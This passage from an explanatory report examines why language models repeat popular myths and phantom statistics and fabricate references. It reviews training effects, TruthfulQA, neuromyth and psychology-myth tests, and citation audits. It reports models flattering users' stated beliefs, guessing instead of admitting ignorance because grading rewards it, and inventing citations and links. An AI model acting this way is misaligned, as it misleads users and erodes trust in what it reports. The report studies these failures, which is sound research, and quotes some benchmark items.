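The wording of the prompt affects whether the model repeats the claim or debunks it. If the phrase "is it true that" appears in 20 of the debunkings and 10 of the assertions, a question with that phrase would get a debunking two thirds of the time. A prompt that begins "People remember 10% of what they read" makes the model more likely to repeat the claim. If all 30 debunkers quote the figures before rejecting them, all 100 texts continue with the remaining figures, and the model will almost certainly do the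 same.

Later training can change this a lot. Developers commonly reward the answers that raters prefer and penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that grows with the strength of the preference. If raters favour debunking and the factor is 20, odds of 30 to 70 for debunking become 600 to 70, and the model debunks the pyramid in about 90% of its answers. If the raters believe in the pyramid, the same factor makes the model assert it 98% of the time.

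In the closest experiment to this example, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on problems, mostly mathematical, that appeared with both correct and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, compared with the 50% expected from pure imitation. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, this advantage disappeared in all but one version of the experiment. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models assigned the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When it supplied 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs.

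Phantom statistics resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors, because hundreds of authors give nearly the same percentages. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and get much more training.

False training text has less effect on a model that has already learned the right answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of Qwen2.5 models on true and false versions of well-known facts, such as the capital of France. The models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases when 10% of the new texts were false, in 27–33% when half were false, and in over 55% when at least 90% were false. The learning pyramid has no well-known true figures to compete with its false ones, so this resistance may not carry over.

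### Why models guess

Later training could also teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores better than admitting ignorance, because it earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed used this kind of grading. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

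"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold, and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points.

The argument shows that models have an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of their guessing the incentive causes. It also explains invented references better than phantom statistics. When a model can't recall an obscure paper, the honest reply is "I don't know", and the incentive is to guess instead. But a model asked for the source of the learning pyramid can get full marks without guessing, because it can learn from debunkings that nobody has found a study behind the pyramid.

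### How well models recall references

Kalai and Vempala say that their bound does not explain why models invent references to publications. Few references occur only once, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may instead be limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to store much more than titles.

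In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) tested whether models recall frequently cited papers better. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing.

Among 81 references to real papers, the similarity between the generated and true details correlated with the logarithm of the citation count at 0.75. Niimi also found that references above the median of 818 citations scored an average of 1.245 out of 2, compared with 0.725 for those below it. That comparison is weaker evidence because it includes the 17 invented papers, which have no citations and so can only have lowered the less-cited group's average.

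A follow-up, Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), analyses the same 100 references, so it isn't an independent confirmation. It uses a fitted curve to put the start of reliable recall at around 90 citations. It puts nearly word-for-word recall at 1,248 citations, but that is only the lowest count among the references Niimi judged to be in the near-perfect range, and some papers with far more citations still came out wrong. One reference to a paper cited 19,612 times had the wrong year and a title that seemed to mix it with a survey article.

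These results cover one model and one field, and citation counts are only a stand-in for how often a reference appears in the training text. The prompt allowed the model to leave uncertain details blank but required a list of papers with no explanation, which probably encouraged guessing. But a paper with 50 citations must appear in the literature many times, so poor recall of such papers supports Kalai and Vempala's view that invented references have a cause other than the model seeing a fact only once in training.

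Invented references often combine real parts. In Niimi's opening example, from marketing research, GPT-4.1 cited a non-existent 2010 article with real researchers' surnames, the opening words of a real title and the name of a real journal.

### How a claim loses its source

Niimi's follow-up also shows which parts of a reference a model retains. In the 68 partly wrong references, the accuracy of titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts, while that of co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many places but seldom give the other details outside reference lists.

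The same reasoning applies to a claim and its source. Suppose 100 texts give the pyramid's percentages, and 60 name no source, 15 name Edgar Dale, 10 name the National Training Laboratories, and the other 15 each name somebody different. All 100 texts make a model more likely to repeat the percentages, but only 15 make it more likely to attribute them to Dale. A model that imitates these texts will usually state the percentages without a source. If a user asks for one, the model will name Dale more often than anyone else, because 15 of the 40 texts that name a source name him.

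The numbers are invented, but many academic articles present the pyramid without a citation, and training on those articles cannot supply the missing source. The model also doesn't learn which website or journal a text came from unless the text names it or developers attach that information.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model could do better than imitating the majority if it learned that some sources are more reliable than others. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports fine-tuning models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two named sources. The training data also included unsourced descriptions, which agreed with one source more often than the other. In every condition, the models learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

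Such learning requires independent evidence about which sources are right. Ordinary text provides plenty of this evidence for capital cities but very little for a statistic that sources have copied from one another. Fine-tuning on a small set of specially written texts also differs greatly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Models may rely on style instead. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), researchers trained models on conflicting information written in ten styles. The models preferred the versions written like textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia articles. Preferring these styles is sensible on average, but it would favour the learning pyramid, which has appeared in hundreds of peer-reviewed articles.

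Evidence from pretraining itself is mixed. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of Google's PaLM-2 models with the verdicts of fact-checking articles. Balanced accuracy, which weights true and false claims equally, rose with model size from near chance to as much as 80%. The study did not vary the sources in the training text, so the larger models may simply have learned more facts.

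*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models obvious truths and falsehoods as examples, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Over the course of pretraining, the models moved back and forth between following what is true and what merely sounds true, so more pretraining did not steadily improve their answers.

### Models after fine-tuning and with search

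The bound for facts seen once applies to calibrated models, and later training usually makes models less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before that training, but less closely afterward. Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, which have had no later training. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers, used a calculator for sums and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. The bound therefore can't predict a current chatbot's error rate, but it does show which questions a chatbot without search must either guess at or decline to answer.

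Search helps most with those questions because a single page can supply a fact the model never learned. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built only from the training text could help. But when a search finds nothing convincing, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

A search for a phantom statistic may return debunkings, or it may return only repetitions. If a search engine drew five pages at random from a web in which 70% of the relevant pages assert the pyramid, all five would assert it 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the model would see at least one debunking. Real search engines do not pick pages at random, and the model would still have to favor one critical page over several that state the claim confidently.

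Models from 2025 often failed to ignore unreliable sources, even when told to. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable source, such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, and text attributed to Reddit, and instructed them to leave the unreliable source out of their summaries. The Reddit text influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the model and the reliable source. Another language model graded the summaries. Newer models may do better.

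## Tests of whether models repeat popular falsehoods and misquotations

If models repeat common falsehoods because they imitate their training text, models that imitate it better should repeat more of them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this prediction with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Its most famous finding was that larger models did worse. That finding no longer holds, but many researchers still use the test.

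### TruthfulQA

The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law, proverbs and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin and colleagues tested their first draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They then graded answers by hand, counting an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful.

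With an ordinary prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 20% of the questions. The best prompt, which described a professor who avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain, raised this to 58%. Most of the gain came from the model declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. A human participant was truthful 94% of the time, and both truthful and informative 87%.

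These figures show that GPT-3 often repeated misconceptions, but they are poor evidence that it did so more than people do. The human figure comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Lin and colleagues also removed questions that were easy for GPT-3, and did not screen the questions against people in the same way.

The finding about size was better supported. The smallest GPT-3 was truthful on 37% of the questions, and the rate fell with each larger version. On the mirror question, the smallest version gave a useless answer about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The screening can't fully explain this, because truthfulness also fell with size, from 44% to 27%, in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that wasn't used to screen the questions. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question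 to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. For example, the largest GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies, but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies.

One of the 38 categories is misquotations. Categories average only about 21 questions, so a score for misquotations alone would be very imprecise.

### Larger models no longer do worse

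The trend began to reverse soon after the test came out. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that the largest versions of several newer models beat the smaller ones, though scores improved slowly with size. One of these models, from Anthropic, still did worse at larger sizes unless its developers had trained it to behave as if it had a prompt encouraging honesty.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a similar reversal in six of eleven other tasks where larger models had done worse. It tested models bigger than any in the original study, and performance on those six tasks fell and then rose again as model size increased. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) nevertheless kept TruthfulQA as an example of unwanted imitation, which seems fair for the models Lin and colleagues first tested.

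By January 2025, the most capable models often had the highest scores. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, add that even base models now seem to improve with size. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so later training probably explains much of the chat models' advantage. Lin, Chua and Evans were unsure whether the trend for base models would hold if the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

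A high score on the multiple-choice version is also hard to interpret. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that never sees the questions. It uses six surface features of each answer, such as its length and whether it opens with a negation, and picks the true answer 68.9% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. It can do this because 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. In September 2026, only two of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard scored higher. The models had to answer the questions, so this comparison reveals a flaw in the test and doesn't show that they know less than the classifier. Removing the most revealing pairs of answers left 476 of 790, and 14 open models ranked nearly the same on those as on the full set.

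Some models may also have seen the questions in training, because the questions have been public since 2021. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) flagged one open model, gemma-7b, as contaminated in this way.

### Psychology myths

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, compared models with larger groups of people. They asked four models to answer "True" or "False" to 50 statements from a book on the myths of popular psychology, such as "People are either left-brained or right-brained", and then explain each answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 endorsed 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The two human rates used for comparison, from an earlier study of psychology students, were 63% and 51%. An older study of 829 people had found a rate of 43%, also well above GPT-4o's.

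The choice of statements, however, favours the models. The book collects myths that many people believe, so a falsehood that models accept and people reject is unlikely to be in it. TruthfulQA has the opposite problem. All 50 statements also count as false, so a model that answered "False" every time would get a perfect score. Some of the statements are arguable, including one that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people. The test is also small, and the best and worst models are only eight statements apart.

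Koopman and Zuccon also varied the prompt. Models generally endorsed the most myths when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the statement, and the fewest when the user claimed to be very sceptical. In another condition, software searched a general collection of web passages and added the best match for each myth to the prompt. Models usually endorsed fewer myths with the added passage. Llama 4's rate fell from 8% to zero, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%, an increase of one myth. The user's stated belief made much less difference when the prompt included a retrieved passage.

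The models did far worse when the passage argued for the myth. Koopman and Zuccon replaced the web passage with a short defence of each statement, which a model wrote without including any reason to doubt it. Llama 3.3 then endorsed 65% of the myths, slightly more than the students had. Gemini endorsed 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 endorsed only 4%. When the passages argued against the myths, GPT-4o endorsed 8% and the other three models none.

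So for three of the four models, a low error rate from memory gave little protection against a misleading document. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the prompt's wording, "given the following information", could reasonably be read as a request to report what the passage claimed. But a user who searches the web for a phantom statistic may well find a page that states it just as firmly.

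### Myths inside practical questions

Teachers are probably more likely to ask a chatbot for help with a task that assumes a myth is true than to ask whether the myth is true. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested both situations with 20 "neuromyths", which are false beliefs about the brain and learning. A well-known example is that pupils learn better when teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory.

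The team tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (2.0), along with DeepSeek-V3. They first asked whether each myth was correct, then asked for something a teacher might want, such as resources for "my visual learners", and checked whether the answer challenged the assumption. Two further versions added instructions to this practical question. They gave each model every prompt 14 times. The table shows the share of answers that accepted the myth or failed to challenge it.

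| Prompt | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement correct? | 27.1% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Practical question that assumes the myth | 65.0% | 66.4% | 51.1% |
| Practical question, asking for scientific evidence | 55.7% | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Practical question, asking for evidence and for correction of unsupported assumptions | 24.3% | 21.1% | 13.7% |

In most earlier studies, teachers wrongly accepted 40% to 60% of such statements, so the models did better on the direct question. They weren't simply rejecting everything, because they also judged 16 true statements about the brain and got only 6% to 17% of those wrong. (The paper's methods section says that the models accepted all the true statements, which its own results contradict.)

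The models' error rates on the practical questions aren't directly comparable with the teachers' rates, though they appear as bad, because no teachers answered those questions, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge. A teacher who believes in learning styles would presumably help a colleague plan for visual learners without objecting. The scoring is also strict in counting an answer as an error if it suggests diagrams and videos for visual learners, even if it never claims that learning styles affect results. Such an answer leaves the user's belief in place, which is less harmful than stating the myth to someone who had never heard it.

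### Recognising a myth and using it

A model is more likely to debunk learning styles when asked whether they exist, because texts that debunk them often include that question. A request for lesson ideas based on learning styles resembles texts by people who already accept them, and a model can write what looks like a good lesson plan without mentioning whether the idea is true. So a model can reject a myth in one conversation and rely on it in the next. People are inconsistent too, but a teacher who has learned that learning styles are a myth probably won't plan lessons around them. A score on true-or-false questions is therefore a better guide to what a person will write than to what a model will write.

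Richter and colleagues blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes or assumes. Two of the team give teachers the same explanation in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025). The team's experiment didn't isolate this cause, but other studies show that sycophancy exists. One example is the effect of "I truly believe" in Koopman and Zuccon's prompts. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that models shift towards an answer when a student suggests it. In GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, the suggestion greatly changed the probabilities of the possible answers. More capable models tended to shift less.

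Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models available in December 2025 and found that the more strongly a question assumed a claim, the more often they agreed with it, whether it was true or false. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall but also more decisive, so some of their wrong answers were more confident. When models agreed with a false claim, their written reasoning sometimes used facts selectively to support it.

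Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests Minerva-7B on 25 falsehoods, each worded in five ways. When a question took the falsehood for granted while asking about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", the model didn't correct it in 18 of 25 cases. That number fell to three when the prompt stated the falsehood openly as a premise, and to one when a leading question contained it. If agreeing with the user were the main cause, the model should have accepted openly stated falsehoods at least as often as assumed ones. It seems more likely that it answered the question without checking the rest of the sentence. The experiment covered only 25 falsehoods and one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

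*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deferring to a source is different from agreeing with a user. If so, the 65% in Koopman and Zuccon's experiment measures deference to a passage, and training a model to disagree with its users more often might not reduce it.

None of these error rates measures how often chatbots pass on myths in everyday use, since that depends on how often people's questions contain them. Richter and colleagues wrote their questions with the help of working teachers, which makes the questions realistic but not representative. Other researchers look for questions that models tend to get wrong. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a team collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and used models to turn them into difficult patient questions. One of the myths is that everyone with colorectal cancer needs a colostomy bag for life. Such questions are useful for finding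 weaknesses, but models will probably fail on them more often than in ordinary conversations.

### A contrary result on autism

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) report in *When Machines Get It Wrong* that models do worse than people even on direct statements. They gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Eighteen were myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts, two of which were repeats. The error rate was 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people. The researchers suggest that people learn from knowing autistic people, which a model cannot do.

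The paper's tables, which list the share of participants who agreed with each statement, don't support its figure for humans. On average, 22% agreed with a myth and 28% failed to agree with a fact, which gives an overall error rate of about 24%. If that is the right figure, people did even better than the study reports. But the discrepancy also makes it unclear how the models' rates were calculated.

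The reported error rates may be averages of agreement with all the statements, true and false. For people, that average is 37% without the repeated items, close to the reported 36.2%, and the description of the method also refers to averaging "proportions of agreement". Such an average is not an error rate, because someone who accepted all ten facts and rejected all 18 myths would make no errors but still score 36%. A model could then get a higher "error rate" than people partly by accepting more of the facts.

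This explanation is a guess that can't be checked against the paper, which gives no scores for the models on individual statements and doesn't identify the exact versions. The statistical test is also doubtful. If each model answered each statement once, there were only 84 model answers, and a difference of 8.6 percentage points would not be significant at the usual threshold (z would be about −1.6, not the reported −2.59). Until the item-level results are available, the study is weak evidence that models repeat autism myths more than people do.

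People may be less credulous than models on other tasks. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how readily people and models see a link between frequent behaviours and frequently mentioned groups. Most of the models saw this link more strongly than the human participants did. On a scale of conspiracy belief from 1 to 7, people averaged 4.34, and most models also scored above the midpoint of 4. Seeing a pattern that isn't there is a different error from repeating a familiar myth, so this doesn't contradict the results on psychology and neuromyths.

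All three comparisons on myths used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The advantage on direct questions has probably grown, because TruthfulQA scores rose with capability. Whether models have improved on practical questions is harder to predict, because the 2026 work on presuppositions found that the weakness persisted in reasoning models.

### Who said it?

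Tests of popular myths rarely measure whether models know who made a claim. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could name who wrote thousands of quotes, without search and with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, naming the right author for 21% to 27% of the quotes. At least six of the other models scored below 10%.

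The choice of quotes partly explains these low scores. The team was testing whether models credit some groups more reliably than others, so it matched authors by fame across race and gender, using the number of Google results for each name. A typical author had about 100,000 results, far fewer than Gandhi would have. Accuracy rose with fame in every model. Even among equally famous authors, GPT-5.1 and Claude were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black men or for women of either race.

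When nobody asks for the author, models often leave the name out. Berman and colleagues also asked models to briefly summarize the context in which each quote was written. On one of their two sets of quotes, GPT-5.1 named no author for about 58% and the right author for 13%. That leaves 29% with a wrong name, so about seven in ten of the authors it named were wrong. This may slightly overstate the error rate, because the software that looked for names could have picked up other people mentioned in the summary. When the prompt included the author along with the quote, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name in only 4% to 12% of cases, depending on the group, and Claude failed in less than 3%.

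These are mostly failures of memory, and a wrong name for an obscure quote is more likely to be a fabrication than a repetition. To measure repetition, researchers would need quotes that the public regularly credits to the wrong person. The benchmark could penalise a model for getting these right, because it takes its attributions from an existing corpus of 500,000 quotes. If the corpus credited "be the change" to Gandhi, a model that answered "Arleen Lorrance" would be marked wrong. Berman and colleagues didn't test people either. Most people would probably recognise far fewer than a quarter of the quotes, but they might be more willing to admit that they don't know.

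### From myths to phantom statistics

None of these tests is made up of phantom statistics. The closest item is the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, which appears in both the psychology and neuromyth tests. The practical version of the neuromyth test includes a request for exercises to unlock the other 90%. TruthfulQA has a question on the same subject, and GPT-J, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, gave a different false figure, replying that a person typically uses about 20%.

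The myth tests are a reasonable stand-in for famous, much-debunked phantom statistics such as the learning pyramid. A 2025 model that could reject most neuromyths when asked directly could probably reject the pyramid too, but it would probably still help a trainer design a course around it. The tests are a poor guide to obscure figures, such as the estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover. If nobody has published a debunking of such a figure, a model may have seen it only in texts that state it as fact.

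True-or-false questions are the wrong format for a number that might be correct, such as the claim that irrigation accounts for 70% of water withdrawals. The best answer is that the figure is plausible but poorly sourced, which is neither "True" nor "False". In a more suitable test, the model would give the figure, then its source, and then complete a writing task in which the figure would be convenient. To find out whether models repeat phantom statistics more often than people do, researchers would have to give people the same tasks.

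## Tests of whether the references models give exist

A model may cite a work that doesn't exist as the source for a statistic. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask a model for references and search for each one in databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They class a reference as correct if its details match a real work, distorted if the work exists but some details are wrong, and invented if they can't find the work. Most of these tests don't check whether a real work supports the claim it is cited for.

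*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports an early test that researchers still cite. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, wrote short literature reviews on 42 subjects typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 55% were to works that did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414. Many of the others had a wrong year, page number or other substantive error, so only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors. The models did worst on book chapters; GPT-4 invented 70% of the chapters it cited, but only 8% of the books.

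### When a wrong reference counts as invented

Studies differ on how many mistakes a reference can contain and still count as real. Walters and Wilder accepted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both its title and its authors. Chelli and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, counted a reference as invented if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong. They reported that 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were invented, compared with 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of Google Bard's. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compared only titles and required them to be at least roughly 90% the same.

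If a model gives the correct title of a real paper but the wrong first author and year, Xu and colleagues would count the reference as valid, and Chelli and colleagues would count it as invented. If the model gets the first author and year right but makes up the title, the verdicts are reversed.

The share of references that pass a test can depend heavily on the rule used. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), led to that paper. By this rule, 76.6% of the responses from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were verifiable. But only 28.7% of the verifiable references had an acceptable list of authors, so requiring that as well would have lowered the share of responses that passed to about 22%.

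### An audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) shows how many of the references counted as fabricated can be real works. Naser tested ten models, most of them small or mid-sized, without search, on 101 subjects from structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence. For each subject, he asked for influential papers and, separately, for recent ones, and gave every prompt three times. The instructions told the models to list at least eight papers but to cite only those they were confident existed.

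Software looked up each reference in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser classed any reference scoring below 80 as "hallucinated". By this standard, 41.7% of the 69,557 references failed. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. He then sorted the failures by score. The last column of the table converts his percentages into shares of all the references.

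| Score | Naser's category | Share of failures | Share of all references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably real | 58.3% | 24.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31.0% | 12.9% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Below 30 | Outright fabrication | 6.0% | 2.5% |

The same answers could therefore support a fabrication rate of 41.7%, 17.4% (leaving out the probably real references) or 2.5%. The first is much too high. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of the "probably real" references, and it classified 71 as real. It also found 8 real works among 75 references that scored below 65. Applying those proportions to the whole set suggests that about 17% of the references were to works that don't exist. The 2.5% figure is too low because an invented title can share many words with a real one. If half the title's words match and the year is right, the reference gets 50 points and counts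 as a near miss, even if the listed authors are wrong.

The cut-off also affects comparisons between models. When Naser lowered it from 80 to 65, the failure rate fell from 45.3% to 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 11.4% to 9.3% for the newer GPT-5-mini. The older model's failure rate went from about four times the newer model's to less than twice.

Even so, 17% may be too low for references that models produce from memory. In one set of prompts, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and asked them to choose five, and the total of 69,557 references seems to include those choices. Copying from a list of real papers is much easier than recalling them. Including these choices would explain why the overall failure rate was only 41.7%, even though 74.1% of references failed when models had to name recent papers and 55.0% failed when they had to name influential ones. It would also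 cast doubt on the ranking of the models, because the two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as most of the others, so choices from the lists may make up more of their totals.

The audit included a control in which the prompts asked models to explain the same subjects but told them not to cite papers or authors. None of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they would do if the prompt neither asked for references nor forbade them.

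### Prompts, subjects and dates

Xu and colleagues gave 13 models a much stricter prompt, which required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references on a branch of computer science and prohibited explanations, apologies and empty lists. Half of the 331,809 references the models returned were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Xu and colleagues describe these rates as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate for ordinary use. The prompt encourages guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

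A model that sometimes declines to give a reference may look better without being more accurate. In the biomedical test of 26 models, 18.5% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6 had a title that the search could not find. For Claude Opus 4.8, released three months later, the figure was 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time. Among the references each model gave, the rates were 18.6% and 21.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Declining is still an improvement for users, who don't have to look for a paper that doesn't exist.

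Whether a user submits questions together or one at a time can matter too. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, asked GPT-5 to cite a source for each answer in a 331-question exam on gum disease and its treatment. When they submitted all the questions together, they counted 51.5% of its citations as hallucinated. Most of these were invented, inaccessible or unrelated to the question, but some seem to have been real works with smaller errors. When they submitted one question at a time, the rate was 32.0%, though in the paper's text they attribute this figure to GPT-4, which did not have to give citations. Claude Sonnet 4, which also got the questions one at a time, had a rate of 5.6%.

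Models do better on subjects with a large literature. In Naser's audit, the failure rate was 26.6% for artificial intelligence and 50.1% for structural engineering. Differences within one discipline can be even larger. In Xu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate was 2.6% for computer vision and 52.5% for a miscellaneous category of computer science. Naser reports that Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

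Models also give invalid references more often for recent papers. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. All the models they tested came out in late 2024 or in 2025, so their training text could have included few papers from 2025. A model without search is therefore especially likely to give invalid references when a user asks for the latest research.

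### Medical tests and the effect of search

Two medical studies from 2026 distinguish distorted references from invented ones. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They switched search off, asked for papers from 2020 or later and told the models not to fabricate. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one.

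*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 and asked for supporting references. Search was available but ran only when the software triggered it, and nobody recorded how often that happened.

| Field | Model | Search | References | Correct | Distorted | Invented |
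|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurocritical care | DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 100 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Neurocritical care | GPT-5.3 | Off | 100 | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| Neurocritical care | Grok-4 | Off | 100 | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| Orthopaedics | ChatGPT-5 | Available | 2,736 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

The orthopaedic result of 7% is probably a little too high, because Bernstein and colleagues counted any study missing from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, as invented. But even with search available, only 28 of the 350 answers had a completely correct list of references.

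In the table, the invention rate of OpenAI's models is 27% without search and 7% with it. Search may well have helped, but the two studies also used different model versions, subjects and date limits. Results also varied widely between topics. Grok-4 made no errors in its ten references on pressure inside the skull, but got all ten wrong on each of two other topics. Each topic was run only once, so the difference could be due to the subject or to chance.

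Xu and colleagues compared the same models with and without search and found almost no benefit. The average rate of invalid references was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence against search, because they added step-by-step reasoning at the same time and ran the search through a third-party service, which may have worked quite differently from the search in each company's own chatbot.

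Models with search can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten systems gave as citations. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. These pages had probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed. The highest rate, 13.3%, came from the "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. The rate for OpenAI's deep research system was only 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain many invented links.

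Even a model that runs a search may write a reference partly from memory. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, returned some non-existent references.

### The newest models tested

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports the best recent result. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 produced 44 references for a literature review, all with the correct title, author, year and journal. This is far better than anything Walters and Wilder saw, but a model that got 6% of its references wrong would still have about a 7% chance of producing 44 correct ones in a row. Only four of the 44 were among the papers a human expert had selected, so an accurate reference list can still differ greatly from a specialist's.

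A much larger test asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 published papers, once with little reasoning and once with a lot. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that more reasoning made the references easier to verify. It also warns that a publication may exist even if no match is found.

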